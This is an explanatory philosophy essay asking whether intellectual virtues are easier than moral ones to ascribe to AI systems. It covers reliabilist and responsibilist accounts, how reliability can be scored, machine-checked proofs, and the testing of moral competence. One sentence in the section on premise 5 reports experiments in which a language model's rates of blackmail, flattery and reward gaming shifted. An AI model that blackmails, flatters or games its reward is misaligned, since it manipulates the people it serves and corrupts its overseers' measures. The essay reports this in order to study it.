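# Whether Epistemic Virtues Are Easier to Ascribe to AI than Moral Virtues

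## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In philosophy, a virtue is a disposition that is good to have, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, or to bring about a certain result, when the situation calls for it. Giving a stranger a lift once does not make someone kind, because a kind person regularly notices when others need help and gives it.

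Moral virtues, such as kindness and courage, are excellences of character that concern acting and feeling well. A nurse shows courage when she reports a surgeon's mistake knowing that she may lose her job for it. Intellectual virtues, which philosophers also call epistemic virtues, are excellences in getting, keeping or sharing truth, knowledge or understanding. Good memory is one example, and a waiter shows it when he remembers twelve orders and brings every plate to the right guest. Another is open-mindedness, which a juror shows when she has half made up her mind but still listens to the last witness as closely as to the first.

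Some virtues are hard to classify as intellectual or moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, the philosopher Jason Kawall counts honesty as an intellectual virtue because it helps other people gain knowledge. Most people would think of it first as a moral virtue. Aristotle listed practical wisdom (phronesis), the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation, with the intellectual virtues, but *Virtue in the Machine* (Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati, 2025) treats it as inseparable from moral conduct. The distinction is still useful because there are enough clear cases of each kind.

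Several philosophers think that intellectual virtues are easier to ascribe to an artificial intelligence (AI) system than moral virtues, and much of their case comes from one account of intellectual virtue.

### Two accounts of intellectual virtue

People praise a good memory and an open mind for different reasons. Virtue epistemologists, who give intellectual virtues a central place in the theory of knowledge, disagree about which of the two to treat as the model of an intellectual virtue.

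Reliabilists such as Ernest Sosa, John Greco and Alvin Goldman start from faculties like memory, eyesight and reasoning, and consider an ability an intellectual virtue because it reliably yields true beliefs. Sosa defines such a virtue in general as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*). He then made each virtue relative to an environment, a field of propositions and a set of conditions, since no faculty works everywhere. Good eyesight, for example, is enough to tell a car's colour at noon but is little help at midnight. Greco's definition includes acquired habits as well as inborn faculties. *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?*, an abstract on what competence would mean for a machine, gives facial recognition and perfect pitch as examples.

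Responsibilists, including Lorraine Code, James Montmarquet, Linda Zagzebski and Jason Baehr, understand intellectual virtues as character traits, such as open-mindedness, curiosity or intellectual humility, that include a good motive. Code considers epistemic responsibility the chief intellectual virtue, from which the others radiate. For Montmarquet, the chief virtue is conscientiousness, a desire to reach truth and avoid error. He adds that this desire is not enough, because a fanatic can have it, and that impartiality, sobriety and courage must regulate it. Zagzebski holds that a virtue requires success as well as a good motive, but Baehr does not require the trait to reliably deliver the truth at which it aims.

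Each side has cases that support it. When the power fails at night, a person sitting at her desk knows at once that the room has gone dark. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she doesn't need a fine intellectual character to know this; working eyes are enough. Montmarquet's case supports the other side. Aristotle, Ptolemy, Galileo, Newton and Einstein seem more or less equal in intellectual virtue, but they were not equally successful at reaching the truth, so their success cannot be all that people admire in them.

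Memory and open-mindedness can both be virtues, and critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy call the dispute over which are the "real" virtues pointless. A scientific discovery usually takes persistence and thoroughness as well as sharp eyesight. Persistence and thoroughness are themselves truth-conducive, meaning they tend to produce more true beliefs or fewer false ones, so a reliabilist has good reason to count them as virtues. Whether a machine can have such traits depends largely on what makes them virtues. If open-mindedness is a virtue because it is truth-conducive, a system might qualify by handling contrary evidence well, but if open-mindedness partly consists in a love of truth, handling evidence well will not be enough.

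Reliabilist accounts of knowledge are a form of externalism, the view that a belief can be justified, or can amount to knowledge, because of facts the believer need not be aware of, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. For example, a woman may be very good at recognising faces but have no idea how she does it. An externalist can say she knows that the man across the street is her old teacher. An internalist would require her to have a reason, available from her own point of view, for thinking so. The Google DeepMind paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies externalism to AI, holding that a system need not understand truth to yield justified outputs, so long as it reliably tracks truth. Internalists will object to this, and the dispute between the two positions remains open.

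Externalism and reliabilism are different doctrines, as Brogaard (2023) shows with Zagzebski's responsibilism. Her view is a form of externalism because it does not require people to have introspective access to what their beliefs rest on, but it still requires a good motive. So externalism removes the demand that a knower be aware of her own reliability, but not the demand for a good motive. Removing the demand for a motive as well requires a reliabilist account of virtue.

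### The argument and the reply

Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Reliability at reaching truth is enough for an intellectual virtue.
2. Observers can measure that reliability from outside.
3. Such reliability requires no awareness, no motive and no feeling.
4. A moral virtue requires a right motive and right feeling.
5. Some machines are reliable at reaching truth in some fields, and nobody has established that any machine has right motives or right feelings.
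6. Therefore it is easier to ascribe intellectual virtues to AI systems than moral ones.

Premise 1 is the reliabilist account, which a responsibilist will reject. Some reliabilists do not fully accept premise 3, even though it seems to follow from premise 1. Greco holds that whenever people exercise an intellectual virtue, they manifest dispositions that they also show when they are motivated to believe the truth, which indirectly brings motive back into the account. Premise 4 comes from the Aristotelian tradition, in which a virtuous person both feels and acts rightly.

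Premise 5 is worded cautiously because of recent research. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare 2026) discusses experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers found internal representations of emotion concepts in the model, and intervening on them changed its rates of blackmail, flattery and gaming its reward. Zare takes this as strong evidence that the representations play a causal role inside the model, but does not think it proves that the model has subjective feelings. It is therefore no longer safe to say that language models have nothing that plays the part of emotion. The argument can instead rest on the claim that nobody has shown they have the feelings moral virtue requires, though new evidence could change that.

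The reply to the argument is that intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness and intellectual humility require caring about truth, and that a machine may lack this motive just as it may lack good moral ones. If so, reliable output is not enough for either kind of virtue, and intellectual virtues are no longer easier to ascribe to AI than moral ones.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard holds a view of this sort. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports his argument that people cannot offload humility, conscientiousness and tenacity onto technology, because these require motivation, effort and reflection. Marchal and colleagues, who are friendly to the idea of machine virtue, also lend the view some support. They say that present AI agents are not explicitly truth-seeking and pursue accuracy largely as a means to satisfy some external demand, such as a reward in training.

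### Who makes the argument

*Virtues for AI* (Ohlhorst 2024), a survey of the kinds of virtue an artificial system might have, comes closest to stating directly that epistemic virtues are easier to ascribe to AI than moral ones. Many philosophers are reluctant to call an AI system an agent, and a system that isn't an agent can hardly have traits governed by good motives. Ohlhorst describes a conservative and a liberal response. The conservative response limits artificial virtue to reliabilist virtues, which don't require agency, until there are systems that can seriously be called agents. The liberal response treats agency as a matter of degree and grants a little of it to any system that can weigh reasons before a decision. Ohlhorst's rudimentary example is LIDA, a software architecture that borrows from theories of human cognition. Ohlhorst judges reliabilist models of epistemic virtue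 to be arguably "the easiest to implement in AI systems", partly because of the doubts about agency and partly because reliability is simple to benchmark.

Ohlhorst's two reasons concern implementing virtues, but they also apply to ascribing them. An engineer implementing a virtue wants a target that a team can reach and then check, whereas someone ascribing a virtue wants to know what must be true of the system for it to have that virtue. If reliabilist virtue doesn't require agency, the system has to meet fewer conditions, and if reliability is simple to benchmark, checking whether the system meets them is easier.

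Ohlhorst considered ChatGPT, Bing and Bard unreliable about facts and thought they had at most a practical virtue, producing plausible text. This verdict was about early chatbots and is a poor guide to current systems. It does help clarify that the argument is about which kind of virtue a machine could most easily have. Whether a given machine has that virtue has to be tested.

To survey the field, Ohlhorst sorts virtues along three dimensions.

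| Dimension | What it settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | What the virtue is an excellence in | Moral, epistemic, aesthetic or practical |
| Norm | What makes the disposition excellent | Agent-based: it is a basic excellence, a trait of an admirable exemplar, or the good working of the agent's own capacities. Value-based: it serves an external good such as truth, the agent's flourishing, or the community's flourishing |
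| Mode | How the disposition relates to that norm | Reliabilist (it regularly delivers the good) or responsibilist (a good motive governs it) |

A program that reliably diagnoses cancer from clinical data would have a virtue in the epistemic domain, with truth as its norm, in the reliabilist mode. Ohlhorst then places the published proposals for artificial virtues in this grid, and they are unevenly spread. Among responsibilist proposals, the moral column has an entry for each of the six norms and the other three columns are empty. Among reliabilist ones, three works appear under the epistemic heading, and Ohlhorst could find only one proposal for a properly epistemic virtue, a virtue of inventiveness. Ohlhorst considers this imbalance a serious oversight, since most uses of AI are epistemic or aesthetic, and since on Aristotle's view moral virtue depends on epistemic virtue. If the argument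 is sound, researchers had put most of their effort into the kind of virtue that machines are least likely to have.

The grid also shows a mismatch in the argument, which compares two domains, while Ohlhorst's remark about ease compares the two modes. The argument moves from modes to domains by reading intellectual virtue in the reliabilist way and moral virtue in the responsibilist way. But domain and mode are separate, so there can be reliabilist moral virtues, and the philosopher Julia Driver has defended an account on which a moral virtue is a trait that produces good outcomes. Someone who read both kinds of virtue in the same way might find no difference in ease to explain.

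Other writers draw a similar contrast for different reasons. Gounaris and colleagues hold that functional virtues, like the clear sight of an eye, and intellectual virtues can for the most part apply to AI systems, while moral virtue "remains debatable" because it depends on freedom to choose and machines operate within ends that others set for them. Drawing on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, Tabaczek argues in *Virtuous AI?* (2024) that a lack of emotion might be no problem for intellectual virtues, since rational thought may be able to do without it, but that moral virtues necessarily involve emotion. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) makes a similar division. It leaves temperance and bravery to humans because of their link with anger and fear, and proposes honesty, in the sense of a degree of truthfulness, as a virtue to start with in machines.

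Tabaczek only partly supports this argument. Aquinas's intellectual virtues include understanding (an intuitive grasp of first principles) and wisdom (which considers the highest causes), and Tabaczek thinks both are specifically human. On this view, today's systems might have analogues that deserve their own label, such as "machine-based" knowledge. The supposed ease of ascribing intellectual virtues to AI therefore depends on which ones are on the list, and the case for AI is much stronger if the list begins with memory than if it begins with wisdom.

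Since Ohlhorst's survey, more work has appeared on epistemic virtues in AI, and it often goes beyond faculties to traits of character. Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to show truthfulness, intellectual humility and a readiness to revise beliefs. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of or how it feels, and conclude that agents which reliably behave in these ways fulfil the same functions as virtuous humans "regardless of their internal states". *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) defines humility as a system's capacity to make the limits of its own reliability visible to users, and separates it from accuracy. On this definition, a system that invents a reference but flags it as unverified does well on humility, while one that gives a correct answer with too much certainty does badly. *The Polite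 Liar* (2025) treats concern for truth as a design constraint, to be met through calibrated uncertainty (confidence that matches how often the system is right), refusal when evidence is missing, and explicit sourcing. Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, thinks algorithms could come to surpass people in visual accuracy and fairness, but that people will likely keep their advantage in creativity and intellectual autonomy. Liu (2026), in *AI Virtue*, looks for a way to judge the worth of AI's knowledge that relies less on older ideas of knowledge work.

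This position is bolder than the one in the numbered argument. Reliabilists commonly call a good memory a virtue without asking about motives. Treating humility the same way means redefining a favourite example of responsibilists by its effects, and the reply disputes whether the redefined trait is still humility.

### Three senses of "easier to ascribe"

"Easier" in the argument's conclusion can mean at least three things, and a person could accept the conclusion in one sense while denying it in the others.

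"Easier" may mean that there are fewer conditions to meet. Counting conditions is generally unreliable, since anyone can split one condition into two, but the comparison is clear when one set contains the other. On the accounts the argument uses, the conditions for moral virtue roughly include those for epistemic virtue. Both require a stable disposition that succeeds in its own field, and moral virtue also requires a right motive and right feeling. Premises 1, 3 and 4 support the conclusion in this sense. They concern what a virtue is, so no experiment on a machine could confirm or refute them.

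"Easier" may also mean that there is better evidence that the conditions are met. Having fewer conditions does not guarantee better evidence. Having blood group O is a single condition, but nobody can tell by looking, while holding a driving licence requires a minimum age, training and tests, yet can be proved by showing a card. Premises 2 and 5 concern this sense of "easier". A tester can measure a system's reliability by asking it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Motives are harder to establish because, as Zare notes, the same output can arise from different internal organisations. But epistemic virtues have this advantage only when reliability is what is being tested. If humility requires a love of truth, a tester faces the same difficulty in ascribing it as in ascribing kindness.

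Lastly, "easier" may mean that people are readier to call a machine careful or knowledgeable than to call it kind or just. This is a psychological claim, and none of the five premises bears on it. Someone may feel that a chatbot is kind because its replies are warm, without having considered what kindness requires, and may never have wondered whether the chatbot is intellectually humble. Such habits can't be inferred from philosophers' distinctions, and they don't show that a machine has the virtue. Psychologists have begun to study them. *Artificial virtue* (2020) examines how people perceive moral character in artificial agents, and Myers and Everett's *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) examines the link people may draw between a machine's intelligence and its morality. Ohlhorst cites a finding that people ascribe some responsibility to artificial agents, though less than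 they ascribe to humans.

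## How far reliability at reaching truth can be measured

Premise 2 holds that observers can measure a system's reliability from outside. To do this, a tester has to mark the system's answers to a list of questions, and also decide how to turn the marks into a score and which questions to count together. The answers don't settle either decision, and either can change which of two systems comes out as more reliable.

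### Two scores for the same answers

Let T be the number of true answers a system gives and F the number of false ones. One measure of reliability is the share of its answers that are true, T/(T+F). Sosa's phrase "surplus of truth over error" suggests another, T−F. If every system answers every question, the two measures rank systems in the same order. They can rank systems differently if a system is allowed to answer "I don't know".

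In an invented example, a tester puts the same 1,000 questions to two systems. System A answers all of them, while System B answers 600 and abstains on the rest.

| System | True answers (T) | False answers (F) | Abstentions | Share, T/(T+F) | Surplus, T−F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0.80 | 600 |
| B | 540 | 60 | 400 | 0.90 | 480 |

B is more reliable when measured by share, and A when measured by surplus. A pharmacist checking a dose will care about the share, because she will act on any answer she gets and can look elsewhere when B gives none. Someone tracing her family tree may prefer A, because she wants as many leads as possible and will check them in the parish records anyway.

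Both measures give odd results at the extremes. A system that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 999 has a perfect share. Guessing raises the expected surplus whenever the chance of being right is better than even, so a system that answers all 1,000 questions and gets 560 right has a surplus of 120, while one that answers only 100 and gets them all right has a surplus of 100.

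In the surplus, one false answer also cancels exactly one true answer. A tester who disagrees with this weighting can give errors a weight c and compute T−cF. A then scores 800−200c and B scores 540−60c, and the two are level when c is about 1.86. So anyone who thinks a false belief is twice as bad as a true belief is good should rank B above A. Testing can't determine the right value of c, because it depends on what the answers are for. The term "truth-conducive" doesn't settle the value either, since it covers both gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

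This is only a mild problem for premise 2, because once people agree on a weight, any observer who does the sum will get the same result. But "more reliable" is an incomplete description until someone has said how much errors matter.

### The generality problem

Suppose 700 of the questions are about common matters, such as the capitals of modern states, and 300 are about rare ones, such as the seats of minor medieval duchies. A gets 665 of the common questions right and 135 of the rare ones. Its reliability is 0.95 on common questions, 0.45 on rare ones and 0.80 overall.

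Someone asks A where a certain duke held court, and A gives the true answer. The process that produced the answer has a reliability of 0.45 if it is defined as answering rare questions, and 0.80 if it is defined as answering questions in general. The figure would be different again for questions about dukes, or for questions in French. The answer belongs to all these classes, so a reliabilist needs to say which class counts in order to say whether A knew the answer or got lucky.

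How reliable an ability is depends on how broadly it is described, which philosophers call the generality problem. Demin and Frolov (2022), in *Machines and Human Epistemology*, apply this problem to a neural network that recognises cats. If they describe the network's ability broadly, as the visual recognition of objects, it isn't reliable enough for knowledge. But if they describe it as the ability to recognise a cat in one particular picture, at one time and in one situation, it is perfectly reliable whenever the answer is true, even if the network was right by coincidence. Richard Feldman, whose 1985 paper on reliability they cite, had already raised this worry about single cases.

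Demin and Frolov think the problem is especially serious for machines. They allow that a neural network can have beliefs, including true ones, on a loose reading of "belief". On a stricter reading, a believer has to understand what its belief means, and they see no satisfactory theory of such understanding. That leaves reliability as the only condition for knowledge that machines can clearly meet, and only on some tasks. When a person's reliability is hard to determine, others can still ask whether she understood the question and what her reasons were. If reliability is the only basis for saying that a machine knows something, then doubt about its reliability is also doubt about whether it knows.

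Demin and Frolov add that a machine's abilities are more specific than a person's, so a network that recognises pictures far better than people do may still fail after an unexpected change that a person would handle easily. They were writing about the narrow systems of 2022, and general-purpose models now cope with much more variety. But that versatility makes it harder to choose a class of cases to test a model on. A model that answers questions about duchies, drug doses and tax law has no single task to suggest a class, as a cat recogniser does. In any case, they doubt that a machine's purpose can solve the problem. They say that being right often enough for its intended task may satisfy a machine's users but does not show whether it has knowledge.

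The generality problem arises for people as well. Sosa's response is to tie each virtue to a field and a set of conditions. This is sensible, and it would have the tester report 0.95 and 0.45 separately, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide the questions. Getting a figure for each class is easier with machines, because a tester can put another 10,000 questions from any class to the same model, far more than a person would agree to answer. Deciding which figure matters is still as hard as it is with people.

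A historian who asks about rare matters nine times out of ten would get true answers from A only half the time, though its overall score is 0.80. On rare questions A's surplus is 135 − 165 = −30, so it would do better not to answer them. If it answered only the common ones, its share would be 0.95 and its surplus 630, and it would beat B on both measures. Abstaining on questions a system is bad at is close to what some of the writers discussed earlier mean by humility in a machine.

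### Proofs that a computer can check

All of this assumes that the tester has an answer key. Many of the questions people most want answered don't have one, and a tester who already had the answers would have less use for the AI. In mathematics, a proof can be checked without anyone knowing beforehand whether the theorem is true. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI system writes a proof as code and a computer checks every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, which makes Lean one of the strongest cases for premise 2.

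On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. According to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Proof checkers such as Lean catch sign errors that human readers tend to miss.

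A theorem that Lean has checked is proved, but someone still has to read its statement to see which theorem it is. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might state it in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That statement would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

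An expert can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The author thinks the success of Axiom's system in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

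The same question arises for OpenAI's release. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers sets out a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. Someone also has to run the code, which can be difficult. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the blog's author ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. People had not yet carried out all of these tests on OpenAI's code, though the author has no reason to think it will fail them.

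None of these checks involves looking inside the model, so they fit premise 2 well. But they still need a competent reader at one point, to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about.

The model's own reliability is harder to measure. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, or 0.4%, but that rate includes only errors found within a day. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and 372 is only about 9% of those. On the others, the model might have abstained, as system B did, or it might have produced failed attempts that somebody discarded. A model that recognises when it has no proof is more reliable than one that produces bad proofs for others to discard, but the published papers could look the same in both cases.

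If a model writes ten proofs for every problem, nine of them wrong, and a checker deletes the wrong ones, the share of correct proofs is 0.10 for the model alone and 1.00 for the model and checker together. It would be unfair to insist on the lower figure in every case, since good mathematicians also discard failed proofs and get credit for recognizing them. If checking is part of how the system normally works, it seems reasonable to credit the system as a whole. But this raises the generality problem again, because the tester now has to choose which process to assess as well as which class of questions. A high score in checkable mathematics is also poor evidence of reliability on questions about medieval duchies.

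### Truth and understanding

Less than a month before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a joint declaration questioning what such results measure (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

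The medallists reason that, until now, solving a famous problem was a certain sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. They fear that machines' solutions will arrive faster than people can absorb them, and that the ideas will "never become fully alive" without mathematicians to develop them. They don't say that these solutions are false or contain no ideas. If their fears are right, the number of solved problems will no longer show how well anybody understands the subject.

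People can also gain understanding from a problem they fail to solve, and a count of solved problems would miss this. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, starting with cubes. He failed, but he says he learned a lot from the attempt. He discovered that if one takes the differences between successive nth powers, then the differences between those differences, and so on, one always ends with a constant. With the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, the differences are 3, 5 and 7, and the differences between those are 2 and 2.

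The declaration drew criticism, including in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before, for instance with computer-assisted proofs. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, so Nguyen sees machine-checked proofs as an addition to their tools. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for and blames the profession's own habits. Departments have counted papers for decades, and Doğan finds it strange to reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

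Nguyen is right that a proved theorem is worth having even if nobody fully understands the proof, but counting such truths doesn't measure understanding. Doğan's complaint bears more directly on the comparison between people and machines. If a long list of theorems is weak evidence of a machine's intellectual excellence, the same is true of a professor's long list of publications.

Intellectual virtues include excellences in getting and sharing understanding as well as truth, so premise 2 covers only some of them. Understanding can also be tested. Examiners ask students why a theorem needs a certain assumption, or where a plausible false proof goes wrong, and they can ask a machine the same questions. But marking an explanation takes judgement, and two good examiners may give it different marks, whereas two computers running the same Lean code should get the same result. Some intellectual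 excellences are therefore harder to measure than others.

### Marking moral answers

Suppose a tester tries to measure moral reliability in the same way, with 1,000 moral questions and an answer key. Some questions are easy to mark. A system that approves of torturing a dog for fun, for example, has made a mistake. Others have no agreed answer. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a doctor may lie to comfort a dying patient, even when they know all the facts of the case.

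One way around the disagreement is to ask people what they think of the system's answers. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025, *Philosophy & Technology*) mentions a study in which people rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. This is good evidence that people liked the advice but much weaker evidence that it was right, since flattering advice might be rated just as highly. The gap between approval and correctness would be widest for a system fitted to each user's own values, which some philosophers have proposed, because it could get the highest ratings by repeating users' opinions back to them. *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, also by Queloz, takes up Muriel Leuenberger's argument against personalised moral advisers.

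Queloz's main argument, which draws on value pluralism and goes beyond disagreement, is that truths about values may not fit together the way truths about geography do. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, so a model that has learned only one of these facts can work out the other. Such connections could in principle let a model fill gaps and correct errors in its training data.

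Pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams hold that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict by their nature, and that there is no common measure for weighing one against another. For example, it can be true that someone ought to tell a friend the truth because it is honest, and also true that she ought not to because it is cruel. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false and there is reason to look for the mistake, but in this moral conflict there may be no mistake to find. She has to judge whether honesty or kindness matters more in this case, and if she chooses kindness, the obligation to be honest remains, which she may feel as regret. Queloz concludes that a model can't rely on the rest of morality to supply what its training data left out.

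Queloz writes about what models can learn, but testers have a similar difficulty. Suppose a tester finds that a model is right about 1,000 places. She can often check doubtful entries in her answer key against others, and she has some reason to expect the model to do well on the next thousand. If moral truths don't fit together, she can rely much less on consistency to catch errors in her key, and success on one set of cases is weaker evidence of success on another. The generality problem would then be worse for moral reliability than for reliability about facts.

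The strength of this argument depends on whether pluralism is true, which is controversial. Utilitarians think that there is ultimately one value and that every apparent conflict has an answer, even if the answer is hard to work out. Kantians also deny that moral duties ever really conflict. For this reason, Queloz makes the argument conditional and claims only that moral truths are "at least partly" unsystematic. The argument allows that there are moral truths. A pluralist can be quite sure that cruelty is wrong and still doubt that anyone could deduce the rest of ethics from such certainties.

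### Testing competence instead of agreement

A tester can learn something about a system's moral competence without knowing the right verdict in every case, by checking how its verdicts change between cases. Suppose she writes 100 pairs of stories about lying to a friend. In half the pairs, the stories differ only in something that can't matter morally, such as the friend's name. In the other half, they differ in something that plainly can, such as whether the friend has asked for the truth. If the verdict changes with the name, the tester knows the system has made a mistake, even if she doesn't know whether the lie was permissible. If the verdict never changes when the friend asks for the truth, she has reason to suspect that the system has missed something, but not proof, because other considerations might outweigh the request.

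A tester might also ask a model which considerations bear on a case. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that Sorensen and colleagues built in 2024 to list such considerations. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it lists values such as honesty and the friend's well-being, and scores each for relevance. This can remind people of values they had overlooked. But Kaleido learned from examples that GPT-4 had generated, so its scores reflect how likely GPT-4 was to bring up a value in such a situation. A tester who used these scores as her answer key would be measuring how much one model resembles another. She would need human judges who could explain their marks, as she would for explanations in mathematics.

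Even a perfect score on such tests would show only that a system knows the answers to moral questions, which is arguably an intellectual achievement. A con man might do very well in an ethics exam and still cheat people. The moral counterpart of T/(T+F) would be the share of situations in which a system acts well, for instance how often a system that handles payments reports an error in its own favour. Observers can count such actions from outside too. The generality problem also arises here, because a system, like a person, might be scrupulous about money but evasive about its own mistakes.

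### A difference of kind or of degree

Queloz considers the objection that science is a patchwork too. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that scientific truths don't all fit into one pyramid with physics at the top. Queloz replies that they still fit together within a discipline or a model, and that the different sciences all describe the same material world. On the pluralist view, ethics has no such underlying world to hold it together, so Queloz thinks the structure of ethical truths differs from that of scientific truths in more than degree.

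The difference between measuring reliability on factual questions and on moral ones seems to be mostly one of degree. Machine-checked proofs are the easiest to mark, and answers about the capitals of modern states are nearly as easy. Explanations of why a proof works, or of why the Roman Republic fell, are harder, and good judges give them different marks. Moral questions vary in the same way, and some are easier to mark than many factual ones. People agree far more about whether it is wrong to torture a dog for fun than about what brought down the Republic. Premise 2 therefore gives intellectual virtues an advantage when theorem-proving is compared with settling moral dilemmas, but the advantage shrinks, and may disappear, when explaining history well is compared with recognising plain cruelty.

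If the pluralists are right, testing moral judgment also differs in kind from testing factual judgment, though only for part of morality. More evidence could in principle settle why the Republic fell, even if historians never find it. But when honesty and kindness really conflict and neither outweighs the other, more evidence would not help, because there is no single right verdict for the tester to put in the answer key.

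## Reliability without awareness or motive

According to premise 3, a system can be reliable at reaching truth without awareness, motive or feeling. But an intellectual virtue requires more than reliability, because a run of true answers may come from luck or from somebody else's work. Ernest Sosa developed a detailed account of what else is required. He meant it to explain human knowledge, but little in it seems to require a human being.

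### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa treats forming a belief as a performance with an aim and assesses it like any other such performance. His usual example is an archer, called Diana in Carter and McKenna's *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*. Her shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows her competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit.

A beginner who shuts her eyes and hits the bullseye has made an accurate shot that isn't adroit. If Diana shoots well and a gust blows her arrow wide, her shot is adroit but not accurate. A shot can also be both accurate and adroit and still succeed by luck. Suppose one gust blows Diana's arrow off course and another blows it back. She shot well and hit the target, but her skill doesn't explain the hit, so the shot isn't apt.

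Sosa calls a belief accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from an intellectual competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. He holds that knowledge at its most basic is apt belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines a competence as a disposition, based in the agent, that would make success at least highly likely in normal conditions. He uses "virtue" and "competence" interchangeably, so on his account a machine has an intellectual virtue if it has such a disposition for reaching truth.

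Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, mentions deep-learning systems that predict from the appearance of a bladder tumour whether the cancer could spread, more reliably than people using standard tools. When such a classifier labels a tumour as dangerous, the label is accurate if the tumour is dangerous, adroit if it comes from the classifier's trained ability to pick out the features of dangerous tumours, and apt if that ability explains why it is accurate.

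Suppose a technician had marked every dangerous tumour in the training images with a blue pen, and the classifier had learned to look for blue. It would be right almost every time on images from the same laboratory, but its competence would be in finding pen marks, and the technician would deserve the credit for the diagnoses. A tester who only counted correct answers would miss this. Aptness can still be tested from outside, by removing the marks and checking whether the classifier's labels change.

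Sosa's later work offers a reply to the objection that the engineers always deserve the credit, even without the pen marks. According to the review of *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it requires an achievement to reach its end "sufficiently through competence", which leaves room for other causes. A woman who sees a bus coming does so through her own good eyesight, even though she owes that eyesight to her parents and perhaps to a surgeon.

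Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts, which he illustrates with driving. A good driver has a lasting basis for her skill in her brain and body, which she keeps when asleep. She also has to be in the right shape, awake and sober, and in the right situation, with a working car and a decent road. The classifier's lasting basis would be the numerical weights fixed in training. It would be in the right shape if its hardware had no faults, and in the right situation if its images came from the same kind of microscope as its training images. Deciding how broadly to describe that situation raises the generality problem again.

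Sosa's conditions don't mention a motive. They cover intentional performances, such as a ballet, and unintentional ones, such as a heartbeat. A heart can succeed or fail at pumping blood without wanting to pump it, and a healthy heart succeeds because of how it works. Sosa says in *Telic Virtue Epistemology* that perceptual systems aim at accuracy in this way, and that the aiming is "functional or teleological, rather than intentional". If a classifier can have an aim of this kind, it can meet Sosa's conditions without awareness or motive.

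### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. A dog that recognizes its owner's car by sound may have such knowledge without any view about how good its hearing is. Reflective knowledge also requires a competent grasp that the belief is apt. Diana, for example, is competent both at shooting and at judging when to shoot. If she chose her shots by tossing a coin, a hit would show only her competence at shooting.

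In Sosa's later work, this second competence has to guide the first. Carter and McKenna explain guidance as, roughly, the right kind of sensitivity to reasons for doubt. For example, a man who learns that his eyesight is failing should become less sure of what he thinks he sees.

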